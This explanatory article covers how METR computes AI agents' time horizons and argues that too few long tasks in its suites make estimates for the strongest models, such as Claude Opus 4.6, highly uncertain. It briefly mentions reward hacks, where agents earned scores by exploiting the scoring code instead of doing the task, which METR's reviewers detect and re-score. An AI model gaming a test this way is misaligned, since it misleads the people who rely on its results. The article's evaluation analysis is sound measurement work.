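# Too few long tasks: the measurement ceiling in estimates of AI agents' time horizons

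## How a time horizon is calculated

An AI agent's time horizon is the length of task that it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do the task. An agent with a time horizon of two hours should succeed in about half of its attempts at two-hour tasks, more often at shorter ones and less often at longer ones. METR, a research non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). Its chart of time horizons by release date has since become a standard reference in arguments about how fast AI is advancing.

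Time horizon estimates are least reliable for the most capable models because METR's first two task suites contain few tasks longer than a working day. Once these models could do most tasks of that length, METR's method of calculation made their time horizons very hard to estimate precisely.

David Rein, a METR researcher, explained the motive for the measure in the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. Tasks in an ordinary benchmark are roughly similar in difficulty. Models start with low scores, improve, and eventually score so close to the maximum that the benchmark no longer distinguishes them. Anyone comparing a model from 2019 with one from 2025 therefore had to compare results from two different tests informally. Measuring tasks by how long they take humans puts both models on one scale, from seconds to hours.

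### The tasks

METR's first task suite, TH1, dates from March 2025 and has 170 tasks from three sources. Software Atomic Actions (SWAA) is a set of 66 single-step tasks that take a person between one and thirty seconds, such as picking out the file most likely to contain a password from a list of four. METR wrote them to measure models as weak as GPT-2. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, which take people from one minute to 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research engineering, each with a human time of eight hours. The second suite, TH1.1, has 228 tasks, and all the additions came from HCAST, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

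One HCAST task, which takes a human nine minutes, is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular dynamics simulation. Another, which takes just under an hour, is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, working out the conversion rules from example files. Fixing a subtle bug in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, takes an expert several hours. One RE-Bench problem takes about a working day. It starts with a language model whose embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses to represent words, have been shuffled, and the task is to recover as much of the model's original performance as possible.

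Each task has to be one coherent piece of work. On *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where it posts its estimates, METR explains that a thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. METR means something more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only in light of the earlier ones.

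### Timing people

METR measures how long a task takes by paying skilled people to do it and timing them. These people, called baseliners, are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. Each timed attempt is called a baseline. Baseliners generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR records their screens to prevent cheating and, on HCAST tasks, pays bonuses for finishing and for finishing faster than others. For TH1, Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 baselines, totaling 2,529 hours of work. METR's own employees did the SWAA tasks in a separate web application, because the usual setup adds seconds or tens of seconds of overhead, which would badly distort the measured time for a two-second task.

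The human time of a task is the geometric mean of its successful baselines, which is the nth root of the product of the n times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. METR prefers the geometric mean because people's times on the same task differ by multiples, and one very slow baseliner would dominate an ordinary average. In a January 2026 note for METR on the limits of the method, Thomas Kwa put the ordinary average about 25% higher than the geometric mean.

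METR leaves failed human attempts out of the calculation, and kept 286 of roughly 460 attempts at HCAST tasks. The argument for this is that people often failed for reasons that would not apply to a model, because they lacked the particular expertise, got bored, or gave up early when the pay scheme rewarded moving on to another task. But a task that only the quickest people finish will look shorter than it is. Kwa and colleagues concede this and think the bias is worst on the longer tasks, where often fewer than half of the baseliners succeed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that taking failures into account raises time horizons by 28–47% but changes their doubling time by less than 10% in every variant of the analysis.

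Some tasks have no usable baselines. For 21 tasks in TH1, METR's researchers estimated the human time themselves. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a statistical study of TH1.1, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report that 29% of tasks rely on an expert's estimate. In RE-Bench, the time was fixed in advance. Baseliners had eight hours to score as high as they could, and the success threshold is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

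All these times measure how long tasks take newcomers. When METR gave baseliners some real issues from one of its own code repositories, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. METR therefore suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelance contractor two hours.

### Running the agents

An agent here is a language model plus a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and returns the results of its actions to it. Each agent attempts every task several times (eight in the original study, six now), with limits on time and on how much text it can process. Code scores each attempt. If the score is a number on a scale, METR converts it to a pass or fail using a threshold meant to represent human performance. For HCAST tasks, the threshold is the target score the baseliners were trying to reach. METR's reviewers then look for reward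 hacks, which are runs where the agent got its score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task, and re-score them where necessary.

The result is a table with one row per run, listing the agent, the task, the task's human time, and whether the agent passed or failed. METR fits a curve to this table rather than using the overall pass rate, because the pass rate would depend on how many easy tasks the suite happened to include.

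### Fitting the curve

The success curve has the form

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the predicted probability that the agent succeeds on a task, t is the task's human time, h is the agent's time horizon, and the slope β sets how fast success falls off as tasks get longer. σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The times t are already in the table, and logistic regression finds the values of h and β that best match each agent's passes and fails. Because the formula uses logarithms, only ratios of times matter, so the step from one hour to two counts as much as the step from eight hours to sixteen.

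When t equals h the two logarithms cancel, and σ(0) is one half. That is why h is the 50% time horizon. For other success rates it is easier to work with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. With natural logarithms the formula rearranges to

p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β

An 80% chance of success means odds of 0.8/0.2, or 4. Setting (h/t)^β = 4 and solving for t gives the 80% time horizon:

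t = h · (1/4)^(1/β)

For an agent with h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, 1/β is about 1.67 and (1/4)^1.67 is about 0.1, so the 80% time horizon is about 1 hour 10 minutes. On the same curve, the agent has an 82% chance of success on a one-hour task, 66% on a four-hour task and 40% on a 24-hour task. With a slope this gentle, the chance of success falls slowly over a wide range of task lengths.

The value of β depends on the base of the logarithm, which is easy to overlook when comparing sources. METR's fit uses base 2, so its β measures the change per doubling of human time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average β of roughly 0.6. That curve is steeper than the one in the example, since each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8 rather than 1.5. At METR's average slope, the 80% time horizon is about a fifth of the 50% one, which agrees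 with Kwa and colleagues' finding that 80% time horizons were four to six times shorter.

The curve has only two parameters, so its two ends cannot bend separately. Kwa pointed out in the note for METR that the 80% time horizon is therefore not an independent measurement. If an agent improves only at very long tasks, the fitted curve flattens, and the agent's 80% time horizon can go down.

The formula also assumes that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. In item response theory, the branch of statistics behind many standardised tests, analysts estimate the difficulty of each question from people's answers. METR instead sets each task's difficulty in advance from the human time, which lets it state the result in hours. Nguyen and Fithian checked the assumption by fitting a flexible curve in place of the straight line. They found the curve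 close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where tasks that differ as much as fifteenfold in human time are about equally hard for AI. A rise in time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is thus a smaller advance than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold.

### Weights and error bars

Many tasks come in families. In one HCAST family, the agent has to construct crossword puzzles of different sizes (3×3, 5×5 and so on), and an agent that can build one can probably build the next. METR gives each task in a family of n tasks a weight of 1/√n so that large families do not dominate the fit. A family of nine therefore counts three times as much as a task that stands alone. It would count nine times as much if all tasks had equal weight, and the same if all families did.

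The confidence intervals come from a bootstrap, which estimates how much a result would vary with different data by resampling the existing data. METR's version resamples at three levels. It first draws task families at random with replacement, so some families appear more than once and others not at all. It then draws tasks the same way within each chosen family, and runs within each chosen task. Finally, it refits the curve to the resampled data and records the time horizon. It repeats this process thousands of times, and the range containing the middle 95% of the results is the 95% confidence interval. For Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4, METR reported a time horizon of 101 minutes on TH1.1, with an interval from 58 to 170 minutes.

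The levels matter because the runs are far from independent. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if runs were independent, an agent's repeated attempts at the same task would all pass or all fail in about 60% of cases, but this actually happens in 83%. A sixth run at a task therefore adds little information, and the precision of a time horizon depends mainly on how many different tasks, from how many families, have lengths close to it.

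Errors of this kind are largely shared between models. If a suite's tasks happen to be easy for their length, every agent's measured time horizon will be too long, so METR is more confident in the trend across models than in any one model's time horizon. The bootstrap also treats each human time as exactly known. ErnestScribbler found that allowing for the uncertainty in those times widens the intervals by 14%.

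### Reading the number

The hours in a time horizon measure how long people take to do the tasks. The time the agent takes does not enter the calculation, so a time horizon is not the length of time an agent can run unattended. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people, partly because they write code quickly and need to look up less.

"Half the time" is an average across tasks of the given length, and a model's success rate can vary widely from one task to another. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on TH1. On tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The time horizon also applies to the kind of work in the suite, mainly software tasks with clear instructions and automatic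 scoring. When METR applied the method to tasks that involve operating a computer by sight, time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter.

METR was mainly interested in the trend. Kwa and colleagues plotted the time horizons of leading models against their release dates, from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. They found that the time horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. METR's later measurements on TH1.1 showed faster growth, with a doubling every 131 days among models released from 2023 on.

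## How many long tasks the suites contain

In TH1, 14 of the 170 tasks take a skilled person eight hours or more, as do 31 of the 228 in TH1.1. No task in either suite takes longer than 30 hours.

| Tasks | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| SWAA, 1–30 seconds | 66 | 66 |
| HCAST, under 8 hours | 90 | 131 |
| HCAST, 8 hours or more | 7 | 26 |
| RE-Bench, 8 hours | 7 | 5 |
| **All tasks** | **170** | **228** |
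| **All tasks of 8 hours or more** | **14** | **31** |

The counts of long tasks come from METR. Kwa and colleagues describe the make-up of TH1, and METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes that of TH1.1. Every RE-Bench problem counts as eight hours, so the split within HCAST follows by subtraction.

In TH1.1, 82 tasks take a person less than four minutes and 31 take eight hours or more. Of those 31 long tasks, 26 take between 8 and 16 hours, and only five take 16 hours or more. Because the success curve depends on ratios of times, it helps to count tasks per doubling of human time. From one second to 30 hours is almost 17 doublings, so TH1.1 has about 14 tasks per doubling on average. The doubling from 8 to 16 hours has 26, nearly twice the average, although METR timed people on only five of the suite's long tasks.

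### Why long tasks are scarce

METR built TH1 to compare models released between 2019 and early 2025, and short tasks were more useful for most of those models. In exploratory work, Kwa and colleagues had used only HCAST and RE-Bench, whose shortest tasks take about a minute. GPT-3 failed every task, so the trend rested on models from 2023 and 2024 and was unstable. Time horizons doubled about every six months across both years, but about every three months among the 2024 models alone. The researchers dealt with this by writing SWAA to extend the trend backward in time, which is why well over a third of TH1's tasks take half a minute or less.

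More long tasks would have added little when METR announced the measure in March 2025, because a task that every model fails cannot show which model is better. *Measuring AI ability to complete long tasks* reported that the models of the day succeeded almost every time on tasks under four minutes and less than 10% of the time on tasks over about four hours. On the eight-hour RE-Bench problems, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an average success rate of 4%, OpenAI's o1 had 7%, and the older GPT-4o had zero. Long tasks became more useful for comparing models in April, when METR added OpenAI's o3, which succeeded in 40% of its attempts at RE-Bench.

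Timing people on long tasks was also hard. METR paid baseliners for up to eight hours per task, and *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes most attempts as effectively cut off at that point. METR therefore couldn't ordinarily time tasks much longer than eight hours.

Even within the limit, a successful long baseline was hard to get. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives METR's rates as $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses of $25 to $150 an hour. Four eight-hour attempts at one task would cost $1,600 to $3,200 before bonuses, and on the longer tasks, often more than half of the attempts failed. Kwa and colleagues applied their own method to the baseliners and got a time horizon of around an hour and a half. They consider that figure artificially low, but it indicates how few long attempts ended in a usable time.

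Scoring is another obstacle because code has to grade every task in the suite, and Kwa and colleagues note that success on a realistic, difficult task is often complicated enough to need a human grader. Their original paper warned that measuring a time horizon of a given length takes many tasks of about that length, and that building such a collection could be impractical for very long time horizons.

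### From TH1 to TH1.1

METR released TH1.1 on January 29, 2026, adding 73 tasks and removing 15. Of the 155 tasks common to both suites, METR revised 53, changing the definition of 27, the human time of 13, and both for the other 13. Most of the removed and revised tasks had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring code or scoring that agents could easily exploit.

The new tasks were existing HCAST tasks that were not in the original study and had since passed METR's quality checks. METR did not write them to address the shortage of long tasks. HCAST has 189 tasks, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, and TH1.1 already uses 157 of them, so a large further increase in long tasks would have to come from somewhere else.

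The update also changed the estimates for individual models, which shows how much they depend on the choice of tasks. Time horizons for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes. Because estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, the doubling time for models released since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. METR also changed its testing software, but when it ran five models on the TH1 tasks with both the old and new software, it found that the switch accounted for a relatively small share of the change. METR's explanation is that the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for selecting them.

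### Fewer independent tasks than the count suggests

The 31 long tasks in TH1.1 are not 31 independent tests. Nguyen and Fithian report that the suite's 228 tasks belong to 79 families, which range in size from one task to 20. SWAA accounts for five of these families, leaving 162 longer tasks in 74 families, or just over two per family.

If the long HCAST tasks cluster at that average rate, the 31 long tasks come from about 17 families. The true number could be higher, because one family can include tasks of very different lengths. A long task may then be the only long one in its family, but its result will still tend to correlate with results on the family's shorter tasks.

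Tasks in different families can also have a lot in common. Each RE-Bench problem is its own family, but all of them are machine-learning research, and in most of them the agent has to maximize a score. Claude Opus 4.5 had a success rate below 100% on four of the five in TH1.1. Its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, improved on all four, from 0% to 100%, 25% to 100%, 25% to 86% and 50% to 100%.

METR tested whether public tasks inflate its results by leaving out the 34 of its 228 tasks whose instructions and solutions it had published, including all of RE-Bench. For most models, this changed the time horizon by no more than 5–10%. For Opus 4.6, it cut the time horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, and the RE-Bench problems accounted for almost all of the difference. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate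 because Opus 4.6 is unusually good at optimisation problems in general. Strength in one kind of problem, measured on a handful of eight-hour tasks, therefore raised the model's measured time horizon by nearly five hours.

### The 14 tasks between one and four hours

A gap in the range of task lengths matters most when the leading models' time horizons fall in or near it. TH1 has a gap around one minute, between the longest SWAA tasks and the bulk of HCAST, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that it limits their ability to measure time horizons of that length. GPT-4 already had a time horizon of about five minutes in 2023, so by 2025 the gap no longer affected the leading models.

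TH1 also has only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, eight of them between one and two hours and six between two and four. *How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 LessWrong post, pointed out that almost all of the year's progress at the frontier had taken place in this range, and criticized people for basing investment decisions and forecasts about AI on 14 tasks.

Its main example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading model when METR published TH1. The model succeeded on about 60% of attempts at tasks of one to two hours, which suggests a time horizon of more than an hour. METR's estimate came out at 59 minutes because the model failed every attempt at the six tasks of two to four hours. Those failures pulled the whole fitted curve down, so it ran below the observed success rates for tasks between 30 minutes and two hours.

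Most of the six were capture-the-flag contests, cybersecurity exercises in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. The post's author suspects that Anthropic had avoided training its model on such work because it could be misused. That is a guess, but the type of task may have mattered more than its length, because Kwa and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed some tasks of more than four hours.

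Chance could also explain much of the result, because six tasks are too few to distinguish a real weakness from bad luck. At METR's average slope, a model with a 59-minute time horizon should succeed on about 28% of three-hour tasks. If the model can either always or never do a given task, it would fail all six about one time in seven even if the curve were exactly right, and more often if the six are similar to each other.

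METR's later figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon are close to the original estimate, at 56 minutes on TH1 and 60 minutes on TH1.1. The two suites share most of their tasks, so this is weaker confirmation than it looks.

The post goes too far in treating the 14 tasks as the whole basis for the 2025 estimates. The success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, so tasks well outside that range of lengths also affect the fit. At the average slope, a model with a two-hour time horizon should succeed on about 77% of half-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks, and results that differ from these rates at either length will move the estimate. The post acknowledges this for Claude Opus 4.5, noting that success on the eight-hour RE-Bench tasks can raise a model's time horizon further.

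One of the post's two other criticisms is that developers could raise their scores, deliberately or not, because the HCAST paper describes the subject of every task. Most tasks in the critical range involve cybersecurity contests or machine learning, areas where AI companies are working to improve their models anyway. METR's comparison of public and private tasks can detect whether a model has memorised particular solutions, but it does not settle this concern, because a model trained on many similar problems would do better on the private tasks too.

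The other criticism is that the exponential trend follows almost automatically from the choice of a logistic curve. The post's author reproduced the trend from each model's overall accuracy alone, assuming the same slope for all of them. A METR employee, commenting in a personal capacity, replied that a different curve also produces exponential growth. The employee attributed the trend to tasks being spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale of human time and models' raw scores on them rising at a roughly steady rate. Another commenter estimated time horizons without assuming any particular curve and got a similar trend with somewhat wider intervals. The post's author then moved toward the view that the logistic fit does not matter much. There was less disagreement about the shortage of tasks. One of the original paper's authors disputed parts of the post but ranked the limited number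 and distribution of tasks near the top of the reasons people overrate or misread time horizons.

By then the newest models' time horizons were moving out of that range. In the same month, METR published an estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes for Opus 4.5 on TH1. TH1.1 followed in January with more than twice as many long tasks, but METR said at its release that relatively few of the suite's tasks were beyond the newest models. Three weeks later METR added Opus 4.6, with a time horizon of about 12 hours. Only the suite's five tasks of 16 hours or more were clearly longer than that. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, describes the expanded suite as already "nearly saturated".

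## How a shortage of long tasks widens the error bars

On TH1.1, METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon runs from 32 to 106 minutes. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6, released a year later, runs from about 5 to 66 hours. The upper bound is about three times the lower bound for the older model and about twelve times for the newer one. The suite has dozens of tasks on either side of an hour, but only five of 16 hours or more.

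### Which tasks locate the time horizon

The tasks that help most to locate an agent's time horizon are those it passes about half the time. Suppose one agent has a time horizon of 12 hours and another has one of 24 hours, both with a slope β of 0.6 (using natural logarithms). The first curve is close to the one METR fitted to Opus 4.6. The formula for the success curve gives these chances of success:

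| Human time of the task | 12-hour agent | 24-hour agent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 99% | 1 point |
| 4 minutes | 96% | 97% | 1 point |
| 1 hour | 82% | 87% | 5 points |
| 8 hours | 56% | 66% | 10 points |
| 16 hours | 46% | 56% | 10 points |
| 30 hours | 37% | 47% | 10 points |

Both agents pass nearly every four-minute task, so another success at that length barely helps to tell them apart. Their success rates differ enough to distinguish them only on tasks that take several hours.

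Statisticians measure this with Fisher information, which says how much one observation narrows down an unknown quantity. For the logarithm of the time horizon, with the slope already known, a single attempt at a task carries information

β² · p(1 − p)

where p is the agent's chance of success. The factor p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25. At p = 0.98 it is about 0.02, so a task that the agent passes half the time is worth roughly 13 tasks that it passes 98% of the time.

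Opus 4.6 succeeded in 98% of its attempts at the suite's 82 tasks under four minutes and 94% of its attempts at tasks between 16 minutes and about an hour. An April 2026 LessWrong post, *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR*, argues that once you know the second figure, the results on the shorter tasks add approximately nothing. By the formula, the 82 tasks together give as much information as six or seven tasks near the time horizon. Even this overstates their value, because 66 of them are SWAA tasks from only five families. METR's actual fit also estimates the slope. The short tasks mainly affect that estimate, and their effect on it can push the estimated time horizon in the wrong direction.

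### Telling 12 hours from 24

If all five of TH1.1's longest tasks took exactly 16 hours, the 12-hour agent would pass 2.3 of them on average and the 24-hour agent 2.8. With one attempt at each, chance swamps a difference of half a task. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to the statistics of language-model tests, gives the standard error of a success rate p measured on n independent tasks as

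√(p(1 − p)/n)

With five tasks and a success rate near one half, the standard error is about 22 percentage points, more than twice the 10-point gap between the agents. A difference is usually called real if it is at least two standard errors, so the standard error would have to fall to 5 points, which requires 0.25/0.05² = 100 tasks.

Tasks shorter than the five longest also help, since the gap is just as large at eight hours. But TH1.1 has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and even if all of them were independent, the standard error would be 9 points. A task of one to eight hours helps somewhat less than a longer one.

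The flat slope makes the problem worse, because the number of tasks needed to tell the two agents apart is inversely proportional to the square of the slope. With β at 0.6, a difference of only 10 points in the success rate near the middle of the curve corresponds to a doubling of the time horizon. At METR's steeper average slope, the two agents would be about 15 points apart on a 16-hour task, and about 45 tasks would be enough.

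More long tasks are needed if some of them are related. Miller compared standard errors that ignore groups of related questions with standard errors that account for them. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the naive one. On MGSM, which asks the same mathematics questions in several languages, it was nearly twice as large. METR's suite has families of related tasks. If the long tasks came in pairs and results within a pair had a correlation of 0.5, a requirement of 100 tasks would rise to 150.

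### Why the interval is lopsided

An interval from 5 to 66 hours around an estimate of 12 hours extends much farther above the estimate than below it. This is partly because the fit works with ratios. An error of a factor of three in either direction would give a range from 4 to 36 hours, which extends 24 hours above the estimate but only 8 hours below it.

The ratios are also unequal for the strongest models. The first four rows of the table below are estimates that METR published with TH1.1 in January 2026. The Opus 4.6 interval comes from Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), whose author works at METR.

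| Model | Time horizon | 95% interval | Estimate ÷ lower limit | Upper limit ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 min | 32–106 min | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| o3 | 121 min | 74–201 min | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 214 min | 117–480 min | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 min | 170–729 min | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hr | 5.3–66 hr | 2.3 | 5.5 |

From the top of the table to the bottom, the lower limit stays at roughly half the estimate, while the upper limit rises from less than twice the estimate to more than five times it.

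The cause is how the bootstrap treats a small number of failures. A strong agent's fitted curve falls to 50% mostly because of its failures on the longest tasks, and there are few of these failures. According to Planned Obsolescence, the suite had 19 software-engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, leaving five that it never solved.

Each round of METR's bootstrap draws 79 task families with replacement from the suite's 79, so each family has a 37% chance of being left out. Suppose the failures holding the curve down all come from three families. About 5% of the draws will then contain none of the three. Only 2.5% of the draws exceed the upper limit of a 95% interval, so the draws without those failures could alone determine that limit. In such a draw, the agent passes most of the remaining tasks at every length. The curve is therefore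 still high where the suite ends, and the point where it reaches 50% has to be extrapolated from its slope, which might put it at 60 hours or at 600. If the failures were spread over six families, only about one draw in 500 would miss them all.

A draw can also leave out long tasks that the agent passed, but this distorts the estimate less because the agent also passed many tasks of one to eight hours, and those keep the curve from falling too early.

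In extreme cases, a bootstrap draw produces no usable curve. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, a reanalysis of METR's data, Zhao (2026) checks every bootstrap fit for such failures, including curves that don't fall as tasks get longer. If more than 5% of the draws behind an interval fail, Zhao excludes that interval from the count.

When models outgrow an ordinary benchmark, their scores bunch together just below the maximum. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024. A time horizon has no maximum, so when a model passes most of METR's longest tasks, its estimated horizon keeps rising and the upper end of its error bar rises faster.

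### The estimates for Opus 4.5

In December 2025, METR published an estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on TH1, with an interval from 1 hour 50 minutes to 21 hours 8 minutes. (The original announcement gave the upper limit as 20 hours 25 minutes.) METR said at the time that it did not think the upper limit reflected the model's actual capabilities. The suite had too few long tasks to rule out a 20-hour time horizon, but METR's staff would have been surprised by one, given their experience using the model and its results on other tests.

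A month later, in the note on the method's limits, Kwa insisted that METR's error bars should be taken seriously and said he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Both values are well inside the interval, so he was not contradicting the announcement. The interval covers the values consistent with the results on these tasks. The bootstrap does not account for METR's other reasons to doubt the highest of those values.

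The move to TH1.1, which raised the number of long tasks from 14 to 31, was close to an experiment. The estimate for the same model rose by only 11%, to 320 minutes, while the interval narrowed to between 170 and 729 minutes. The upper limit fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

The narrower intervals came from the new tasks, not from the testing software, which METR had also changed. When METR ran Opus 4.5 on the old tasks with the new software, the interval was 106 to 1,258 minutes, almost as wide as before. Even with the new tasks, METR still called the intervals very wide.

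### The estimates for Opus 4.6

The improvement lasted for one model generation. On February 20, 2026, METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, with an interval from 6 to 98 hours, according to Blockchain News' *Claude Opus 4.6 sets new benchmark*. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," David Rein wrote on Twitter, in a post that Lee quotes.

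The figure of about 12 hours dates from March 3, when METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The code had been subtracting a penalty that grew with the square of the slope, which made every fitted curve slightly too flat. For strong models, a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. METR reports that removing the penalty lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones. The new interval, from about 5 to 66 hours, is narrower than the first. But the mistake had raised the headline estimate by two and a half hours, when it would have had little effect on an estimate in the middle of the suite's range.

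METR's staff took the upper limit seriously this time. In Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), a Sky News report, Joel Becker of METR said the organization was "increasingly nervous" about its published measurements and described the range for Opus 4.6 as "real uncertainty". A METR employee commenting on *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR* agreed that the model's true time horizon was beyond what TH1.1 could measure accurately.

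### The pull of a few tasks

Becker also told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the 14.5-hour estimate to about 8 or 20 hours. That probably overstates the effect of most single tasks, since leaving out all 34 public tasks cut the later estimate from about 12 hours to about 7.

But the five RE-Bench problems caused almost all of that drop, so a few tasks can dominate the result. One reason is that the model scored far above its own curve on most of them. An agent with a 12-hour time horizon and a slope of 0.6 should pass an eight-hour task 56% of the time. Opus 4.6 succeeded in at least 86% of its attempts at four of the five, and each of those results pulls up the long end of the curve.

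The other reason is that each RE-Bench problem is its own family and so gets full weight. Together, the five problems have the same weight as 15 tasks from nine-task families.

Neither figure is the correct one, and METR says that using only private tasks would have been reasonable. The lower figure is well inside the published interval, as it should be, because the bootstrap is meant to show how much the estimate depends on which tasks happen to be in the suite. METR considers this dependence the largest source of uncertainty in its results, larger than any choice of curve or weighting.

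### Why more runs do not help

Running each agent 60 times on each task instead of six would barely narrow the interval, though it would be much easier than building new tasks.

Miller divides the variance of a measured success rate into two parts. With n tasks and K runs of each,

variance = (V + W/K)/n

V is the variance between tasks, which arises because the agent is more likely to succeed on some than on others. W is the average variance between runs of the same task. Adding tasks reduces both V's and W's contributions to the error, whereas running each task more times reduces only W/K. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls V data noise and W prediction noise, and notes that averaging over repeated answers cannot reduce the data noise.

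On METR's tasks V is the larger part, because an agent's runs at the same task usually agree. Suppose that an agent, like GPT-5, always passes a third of the tasks near its time horizon and always fails another third, and that each run at the rest is a coin flip. V is then 0.167 and W is 0.083. A success rate measured on five such tasks has these standard errors:

| Runs per task | Standard error |
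|---|---|
| 1 | 22 points |
| 6 | 19 points |
| Unlimited | 18 points |

Running each task six times is worthwhile, because telling a 12-hour agent from a 24-hour one then takes about 72 tasks instead of 100. Unlimited runs would reduce that only to 67, still more than twice the number of tasks of eight hours or more in TH1.1.

### Why comparisons are firmer

METR gives every model the same tasks, so errors from the choice of tasks are largely shared across models. The ratio between the time horizons of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 should therefore be more accurate than either time horizon alone.

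For a plain success rate, Miller shows how much this helps. The variance of the difference between models A and B is

Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance is positive when the two models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. If their scores are equally variable and have a correlation of 0.5, comparing them task by task halves the variance of the difference.

METR used a comparison of this kind when it changed its testing software. It compared o3's scores task by task and found that the model did significantly better with the old software, as did GPT-4o. The intervals around o3's time horizon would not have shown this difference on their own. On the TH1 tasks, the horizon was 94 minutes with the old software (interval 49 to 171) and 78 minutes with the new (39 to 150), so the intervals overlap almost completely.

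In reply to *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR*, a METR employee said that the uncertainty comes largely from the task suite, so differences between models are generally significant even though the individual intervals are wide. This weakens one of the post's complaints, that METR's test cannot tell GPT-4 from the obviously better Claude 3.5 Sonnet because their intervals overlap substantially.

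The published intervals are not enough to compare two models' time horizons, because METR runs the bootstrap separately for each model and so doesn't measure how their errors are correlated. A proper comparison would use the same randomly drawn tasks for both models in each bootstrap round and record the ratio of their time horizons.

Extra runs help more when comparing two models than when measuring one. The comparison cancels out the difficulty that both models share, so more of the remaining noise comes from chance differences between runs. Wang illustrates this with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Treated as separate measurements, two models' scores must differ by about 11 points to be statistically significant. Comparing them problem by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, and averaging over many answers to each problem lowers it to between 2 and 4. The gain on METR's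 tasks is likely to be smaller, because runs at the same task already tend to agree.

Even a comparison needs tasks on which the two models can differ. A task that both always pass doesn't help show which has the longer time horizon, and the strongest models now always pass much of the suite. The 12-hour and 24-hour agents from the earlier example are about 10 points apart on long tasks. With six runs at each of 31 independent long tasks, the standard error of that difference is 11 points, ignoring that both agents attempt the same tasks. It falls to 8 points if the agents' scores have a correlation of 0.5, and to 5 points if the correlation is 0.8. On the long tasks alone, even a doubling of the time horizon would be clear only if the agents' scores were highly correlated.

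Testing models on the same tasks doesn't cancel an error that affects only one of them. Removing the public tasks lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 far more than it changed the estimates for most other models, so its lead over them shrank by nearly as much as the estimate itself. In the note for METR, Kwa says that the error bars on comparisons between models are "a bit smaller", and that it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

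## Why the fitted curve has to extrapolate

METR's bootstrap draws a new sample of tasks in every round but always fits the same kind of curve, so its intervals do not account for the possibility that the curve has the wrong shape. This matters little for most models, because they have many results on both sides of their time horizon, and any reasonable curve has to pass close to them. The strongest models lack the results on longer tasks. METR's fitted curve for Claude Opus 4.6 still predicts about 37% success at the length of the suite's longest tasks, so the curve below that rate is extrapolated to tasks longer than any in the suite.

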